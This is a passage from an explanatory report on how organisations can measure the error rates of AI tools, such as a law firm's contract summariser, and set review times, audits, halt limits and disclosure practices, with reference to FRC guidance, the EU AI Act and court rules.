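| κ = 12.5, reviewers can find every error | 2.1% | 4.3 minutes | 212 |
| κ = 5, reviewers can never find a quarter of errors | 1.1% | 4.9 minutes | 160 |

Slower reviewers should check for less time, because each minute finds fewer errors. In the last row, a better model does help clients. At a 2% draft error rate, 135 faulty summaries would reach them instead of 160, because the drafts would contain fewer of the errors that nobody can find. To learn whether reviewers miss errors because they are slow or because they cannot find some of them, the firm could plant errors and double the review to 30 minutes. Slow reviewers would then catch 91% of errors, but reviewers who cannot find a quarter of them would catch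 no more than 75%.

In all three rows, the current 15-minute review is too long if an escaped error loses the firm ten hours. With κ = 12.5, 15 minutes would be right if an escaped error lost the firm about 23 hours. But averages can mislead, because some errors, such as omissions, take much longer to find than others. Reviewers with a five-minute limit might catch the wrong dates but run out of time before noticing the missing liability cap, which could do far more harm.

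Lijo also tried search curves with different shapes. The logarithmic formula no longer held, but over-trusting reviewers still never let fewer errors through than well-informed ones, and never spent longer checking. That conclusion is therefore more dependable than any specific estimate of checking time.

Finally, κ may rise as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can become more expensive, because people often miss rare errors. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. If the firm's draft error rate fell from 3% to 2% but κ rose from 5 to 7 minutes, the number of faulty summaries reaching clients would rise from 85 to 119.

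### Other rules for deciding when to check

Manufacturers have a simpler rule, from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that a factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the factory should inspect every part. Otherwise it should inspect only the samples it needs to monitor quality. In one of Deming's examples, testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a faulty one cost $30, which gives a threshold of 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were faulty, so the company was wasting money by testing them all.

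The 4.5% threshold in Lijo's experiment has the same form. Deming's rule has no middle option because inspecting a part is a single test with a fixed cost, but a reviewer can spend two minutes or twenty reading a summary.

Deming's rule also assumes that inspection finds every defect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version for imperfect reviewers, in which review pays only if

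draft error rate > error rate after review + (cost of review ÷ cost of an escaped error).

For the firm's 15-minute review, the right-hand side is 0.9% + 15/600, or 3.4%. The draft error rate is only 3%, so the full review takes slightly more time than it saves if an escaped error wastes ten hours. This agrees with the break-even point of 12 hours per escaped error. A shorter review could still save time overall.

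According to Papadakis, Deming's rule also depends on continuous monitoring, so that no batches from a process that has gone wrong reach the inspection point. A supplier can violate that condition by replacing its AI model without notice. In several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined, the process never became good enough for inspectors to stop checking every item.

#### Busy reviewers and divided costs

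Bartolucci and Vivo also count the cost of keeping other work waiting. If a backlog doubles the cost of a reviewer's minute, the firm's threshold rises to about 1.7%, the best checking time at a 3% error rate falls from 6.3 minutes to just under 3, and the reviewer misses twice as many errors. A busy reviewer may therefore have good reason to check less, but busy periods, such as the end of a quarter, often bring the riskiest work.

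They also show why an average time saving can be misleading. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand and averages 0.85 hours with AI, including repairs. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but 15% come back with errors that take more than two hours to fix. If the team is already busy less than about three-quarters of the time, these long repairs make the average wait longer than it would be without AI.

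A reviewer may also bear only a small part of the harm from an error. If the firm and its client lose ten hours to a faulty summary but the reviewer loses only one, the reviewer's own threshold is 10%, and a 3% error rate gives no personal reason to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a small difference in skill can determine whether a worker does a task by hand or accepts AI output unchecked, and a more capable AI can lower the quality of work because people who are poor at verification are tempted to rely on it.

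The data used to illustrate the model come from a clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched them on every finding in only 39.5%. The difference is two cases, so the example shows how to apply the model but does not confirm it.

#### Choosing which outputs to check

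Some methods find the riskiest outputs instead of setting a checking time for each. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI on six kinds of financial document work and measured how much of the output people would need to review to keep remaining errors below 1%. If a tool gave no indication of its confidence, people had to review everything. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could review 49%, and the remaining errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but errors then stayed below the limit in only 16 set-ups.

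The contracts firm might not benefit as much. When the AI summarised real company filings, its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones. Ahuja also points out that a tool can be worth using even with full review if checking takes much less time than doing the work, as it does for copying fields from a form, but not if checking takes nearly as long.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the organisation decides what share of the AI's errors may go unreviewed, instead of putting a price on errors. People review every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, along with a random sample of the rest, and the threshold moves as they find errors. In the long run, the unreviewed share stays close to the target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor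 scores mean more reviewing. This guarantee is weaker when errors are rare.

The method also assumes that reviewers correct every error in the outputs they see. Suppose the contracts firm lets 30% of its 300 faulty summaries, or 90, go unreviewed. If reviewers catch only 70% of the other 210, they miss 63, and a total of 153 faulty summaries reach clients.

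## What oversight practices follow?

An organisation that has measured its error rates still needs people to decide how much review each use of AI gets, notice when a rate changes, and stop the work if the rate gets too high. The FRC's guidance of March 2026 describes much of this routine for audit firms that use generative AI or AI agents. Most of it would suit the contracts firm equally well. The FRC does not say what error rate is too high.

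### An inventory with owners

The organisation first lists everything it uses AI for. A list compiled from purchase records could miss some of these uses. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the accountancy body's technology faculty board, points out that most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products.

Each entry should pair a tool with a task. The FRC recommends certifying or formally approving a tool for a particular use. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists translating documents, summarising minutes and matching supporting documents to samples among the current and potential uses in audit. One model could do all three with a different error rate for each.

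Every entry also needs an owner who knows the current error rate and can stop the work. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a record that names the reviewer and lists what that person is authorised to decide, what triggers an intervention, and whom to tell. The owner's targets should not depend on how much people use the tool, because that would give the owner a reason to delay stopping it.

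### A trial beside the old process

Before relying on a tool, an organisation should run it alongside the old process on the same documents. Errors in the AI's output then do no harm, and the old process provides a human baseline. The FRC describes a similar practice, where a firm releases a tool to a few audit teams before full certification. Those teams often carry out the usual procedure in full as well.

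The FRC suggests testing four kinds of case. For the contracts firm, these might be ordinary leases, edge cases such as a lease amended by three later documents, contracts from many industries, and contracts that test known weaknesses, such as a liability cap under an unexpected heading. Variety matters because it is hard to predict where a generative tool will do badly. In one of the FRC's worked examples, the firm also includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

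The error rate has to come from a random sample of ordinary work that the developers have not used to improve the tool. In the FRC's other worked example, a firm rewrites its prompts after finding deficiencies in early tests. The new prompts will probably do better on the documents used in those tests than on others, so the final test needs new documents.

US lawyers have looser advice for a task almost identical to the contracts firm's. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) suggests that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to review them all by hand if the tool's summaries of a smaller subset were accurate. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the example doesn't address whether the subset is representative, how serious a missed provision would be, or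 whether the tool might change between the test and the real work. The size of the subset also matters, because a test of 20 contracts that found no errors would not rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

The same opinion allows less checking when a lawyer's experience with a tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Experience is a poor substitute for testing the tool. If a tool gets 3% of summaries wrong and a lawyer notices 70% of the faulty ones, the lawyer has a 35% chance of reading 50 summaries without noticing an error.

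### Full review, sampled review or no use

The trial shows which uses need a person to read every output. Checking is worth the time only above a certain error rate, and that rate is lower when errors do more harm. The table applies this to four uses at the contracts firm, with invented error rates.

| Use | Draft error rate | Harm from an escaped error | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming contracts by type | 0.5% | A few minutes' delay | Check a random sample |
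| Summarising routine contracts | 2% | About ten hours' work | Review every summary briefly |
| Summarising complex contracts | 12% | Ten hours' work, sometimes far more | Review every summary at length |
| Advising whether a client can end a contract | Not measured | The client could lose its premises | Do not use AI yet |

In the last row, the firm has no measured error rate and an error could be disastrous, so it cannot tell whether any amount of review would be enough.

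The firm now spends 15 minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 summaries and catches 70% of the faulty ones. The next table shows what could happen if it spent more time on complex contracts and less on routine ones. The table assumes that a second 15 minutes of review would catch 70% of the errors missed in the first, and that errors are equally easy to find in summaries of both kinds of contract.

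| | 15 minutes for every summary | 30 minutes for complex, 10 for routine |
|---|---|---|
| Review hours a year | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Faulty complex summaries that reach clients | 36 | 11 |
| Faulty routine summaries that reach clients | 54 | 81 |

The total number of errors hardly changes, at 90 and 92, but far fewer are in complex contracts, where the most costly errors tend to be. The firm also saves 500 hours a year, more than the audits described next require. It should test the new schedule with planted errors before adopting it.

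### Audits and limits after launch

Unannounced changes, such as a new kind of client or a model update, can raise error rates after launch. The FRC therefore suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of a tool's output, its patterns of failure and any unexpected behaviour. For the contracts firm, random audits are the most direct way to do this. Auditing 100 summaries each quarter, at an hour each, would take 400 hours a year.

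The firm should decide in advance how many errors would make it act, because after a bad result people will find reasons to carry on. For example, it could audit another 100 drafts immediately if six of the 100 are faulty, and stop using the tool if eight are.

| True draft error rate | Chance of six or more errors | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 1% |
| 6% | 56% | 25% |
| 12% | 98% | 92% |

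With these limits, the firm would rarely halt a tool that still had its original 3% error rate. It would almost always notice within a quarter if the rate had quadrupled, but it could easily miss a doubling. To notice smaller changes sooner, it would have to audit more summaries or accept more false alarms.

Auditing the finished summaries as well as the drafts shows how many errors escape, but it is slow to reveal that reviewers have become careless. Even if reviewers stopped catching anything, a sample of 100 finished summaries would contain four or more errors only about a third of the time. Planting known errors reveals carelessness sooner. If the firm plants 50 each quarter, reviewers with a 70% catch rate will find fewer than 28 about 1% of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for reviewers whose catch rate has fallen to 50%.

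Errors that could cost a client a great deal of money need a different rule. When an audit finds one, the firm should look for the cause and search for other summaries that share it. If the AI has misread one landlord's standard clause, the firm can stop using it for that landlord's leases and recheck the old ones. Halting the tool after every serious error would interrupt work in most years, even if the tool had not changed. If 30 of the firm's 10,000 summaries contain such an error, 400 audits would find at least one in 70% of years.

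A halt also requires another way to do the work. The firm produces about 385 summaries in two weeks. If a lawyer needs an hour to write one unaided, the firm has to find about 385 hours of lawyers' time or tell clients to wait. An owner with neither option will be reluctant to call a halt, so the firm should arrange cover before it sets the limits.

### When to measure again

A measured rate applies to one combination of tool, task and people, so a change in any of them calls for a new measurement. The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool:

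- an update that materially alters its performance
- a materially different use
- performance problems
- changes to standards or internal policies
- the passage of time.

Error rates may also change when different people use the tool. The FRC warns that central testing may justify less confidence when staff write their own prompts, because their choices affect the output. New reviewers may catch fewer errors than the people they replace, even on the same drafts. A firm that opens a second office should measure that office's catch rate separately.

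Suppliers do not always disclose their updates. A hospital that cannot get a version number for its AI scribe, for example, would need to audit the scribe at fixed intervals and ask for a contract clause requiring the supplier to give notice of changes to it.

### Logging errors and disclosing the rate

The firm needs a log of individual errors to see how the tool fails, because an error rate measures only how often it does. The log should include near misses, which are material errors that reviewers caught before a summary went out. The firm catches more than two faulty summaries for every one it misses, so near misses provide most of what it can learn about the tool's mistakes. Each entry should record the model version, the kind of contract, the clause, the type of error, and whether other summaries might contain the same mistake.

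Disclosing the error rate lets clients and the board compare and question it. The firm should give the rate with its date, sample size, unit of count and review standard. It should distinguish drafts from finished summaries, since clients receive only the finished ones. The firm's professional indemnity insurer would also have an interest in these figures, because it pays claims over the firm's mistakes.

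A law firm may worry that publishing its AI's error rate will drive clients to competitors who publish none. It could also publish its lawyers' error rate, so that clients don't compare the AI with a lawyer who never makes mistakes. Large clients could ask every firm that bids for their work to measure errors under the same review standard.

### A page for the contracts firm

The table shows how the firm could put all this on one page. The rates come from an invented year of audits.

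| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Use | Summaries of commercial contracts for clients, about 10,000 a year. Any other use needs its own page. |
| Owner | The head of the contracts team, who can halt the tool without further approval. A lawyer from another team draws the audit samples. |
| Tool | The model version, prompt and settings, with the date of the last change to each. |
| Review standard | An error is anything false, missing or misleading that could change what the client does or pays. Reviewers use the firm's list of required facts. |
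| Rates for 2026 | Drafts: 12 faulty in 400, or 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Finished summaries: 4 faulty in 400, or 1% (0.4% to 2.5%). |
| Review | A lawyer compares every summary with its contract, for about 30 minutes if it is complex and 10 if it is routine. |
| Audits | Each quarter, auditors check 100 random summaries, both draft and finished, and the firm plants 50 errors. |
| Limits | Six faulty drafts in 100: audit another 100 now. Eight: halt. Fewer than 28 planted errors caught: a second lawyer reads every complex summary until the catch rate recovers. |
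| Serious errors | The owner tells any client affected and searches for other summaries with the same mistake. |
| During a halt | Lawyers write summaries unaided. The tool returns only after a fix and a new sample of 100 with fewer than six errors. |
| New measurement | After any change of model, prompt, kind of contract or review team, and at least once a year. |
| Log | Every material error, including those that reviewers caught, with its cause if known. |
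| Disclosure | Clients and the board receive the rates, dates, sample sizes and review standard every year. |

Another firm could reasonably choose different limits and review times. One that summarises contracts worth millions, for example, might halt at five errors.

### Should regulators set a maximum error rate?

The FRC doesn't set an acceptable error rate. It wants firms to have "appropriate confidence" in a tool's output, and leaves them to judge how much confidence is appropriate and how to get it. The number of errors a firm can tolerate depends on how it will use the output and how closely people will review it.

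The FRC's two worked examples show a firm relying more on testing a tool when people check less of its output. In the first, a tool summarises board minutes that the auditor must also read. The firm therefore certifies the tool without requiring perfect accuracy, but would have tolerated fewer errors if auditors did not have to read the minutes. In the second, a tool picks out risky contracts and nobody reviews each choice, so the firm depends much more on the test results.

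Under the formula for escaped errors, a higher catch rate can likewise offset a higher draft error rate. If the contracts firm wants no more than 0.9% of its finished summaries to be faulty, it can accept a 3% draft error rate if reviewers catch 70% of the faulty drafts, or a 9% rate if they catch 90%. Without review, no more than 0.9% of the drafts could be faulty.

There are good reasons not to set a single error limit for all audit work. The work varies widely, and the FRC notes that tests of generative tools are often qualitative. A common limit would also need a common review standard. A strict limit could rule out tools that improve audits. Suppose one of 1,000 contracts contains a serious problem. An auditor who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it, while a tool that reads all 1,000 and picks out 80% of problem contracts has an 80% chance. The FRC accepts this reasoning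 and says firms may tolerate more deficient outputs if the overall risk of a bad audit is still lower.

Without a numerical error threshold, a firm can test a tool, decide afterwards that the errors were tolerable, and claim appropriate confidence in almost any tool. The FRC said in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the guidance was not a response to identified quality deficiencies. That is only mildly reassuring, since the FRC's 2025 review found that large firms did not formally monitor how their tools affected quality.

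A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring each firm to set its own error limit before testing and then report the measured rate, the sample size and the review standard. Firms would keep their flexibility, but the regulator could see what "appropriate" meant in each case. Firms that use qualitative tests could also report a rate. The FRC already suggests structured criteria for evaluating outputs, and if reviewers answer each criterion with a yes or no, the firm can count the results.

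Clark told ICAEW he was disappointed that the FRC's guidance covered automation bias in just one paragraph. The FRC does mention the bias in several places, but only briefly. It tells firms to train staff to be aware of the bias but doesn't suggest measuring how many errors staff catch. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, says the guidance gives too little detail for small firms, which lack specialist teams and depend on suppliers.

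Auditing is also a greater burden for small firms, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the volume of work. An audit of 200 summaries covers 2% of the output of a firm that writes 10,000 a year but 40% at a firm that writes 500. Several small firms that use the same product for similar contracts could share the work by auditing under one review standard and pooling their results, though each would still have to measure its own reviewers' performance.

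### What courts and the EU require

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include some used to rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. The system's instructions must declare its level of accuracy and how the supplier measured it, though the supplier's figure may not apply to the buyer's own documents.

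Article 14 of the Act also requires suppliers to provide systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The contracts firm would want to keep its own log much longer, because a missing liability cap may not matter until a dispute years later.

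None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

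The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to help suppliers comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management has been published, and the rest are still in development. The July regulation also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI tools as well as high-risk ones. Organisations now have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A tool that summarises leases is probably not high-risk, so this may be the only one of these duties that affects a firm like the one in the example.

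Courts have concentrated on individual documents. Several Florida courts had varying rules that required people to disclose their use of AI and certify their citations, and the Florida Supreme Court (2026) decided that a uniform approach would work better. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that judges can sanction people representing themselves as well as lawyers. The rule covers false citations whether an AI or a person produced them, so nobody has to prove how the mistake happened.

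England and Wales may take a different approach to evidence. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, has recommended that people declare when they have used AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The recommendation is not yet a rule. Disclosure makes more sense here than for citations, because a judge who can check whether a cited case exists has no similar way to check what a witness remembers, and may want to know whether AI has changed the witness's words.

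A court cannot learn how often an AI tool is wrong from a declaration of AI use or a signature, so neither could replace the contracts firm's oversight practices.

### Can measurement keep up with new models?

Models change so often that a measured error rate can soon be out of date. An annual audit would be of little use if the supplier replaced the model every few months. A firm can keep its figures current by rerunning a standing test set after every model change, alongside its rolling sample of live work.

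Suppose the contracts firm keeps 200 old contracts and, for each one, a list of the facts its summary must contain. When a new version of the AI comes out, it summarises all 200 again. With the lists already prepared, a reviewer might need 20 minutes to check each summary, so four reviewers could finish in about two days.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 184 | 10 |
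| Old version wrong | 2 | 4 |

The old version got six summaries wrong and the new one got 14 wrong. The two versions did equally well on 188 contracts, so the comparison depends on the other 12, where the new version was worse on ten and better on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the firm had tested each version on a different set of 200 contracts and found the same error counts, a gap that large would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Reusing the same contracts therefore gives clearer evidence from the same amount of work.

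The firm should not use the test set to improve its prompts, or the results will overstate accuracy. It should also replace some of the contracts each year so that the set continues to resemble its work. Because a test set usually contains a higher share of difficult contracts than the firm's ordinary work, the firm still has to get its actual error rate from the quarterly audits.

If the supplier allows it, the firm can keep using the old version until it finishes the test. The FRC recommends this kind of control over whether and how updates reach a tool. If the supplier switches everyone at once, the firm can give every summary the longer 30-minute review until it has the results.

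Very frequent model changes make the measured error rate for each version less precise. If the model changed every month, the firm would have only about 33 random audits of each version. One error in 33 audits gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 15%, which is too wide to justify a light review. The firm could audit more, ask the supplier to keep a version unchanged for longer, or choose another supplier. If it can do none of these, it should go back to checking every summary in full, because it has no evidence that anything less is safe.
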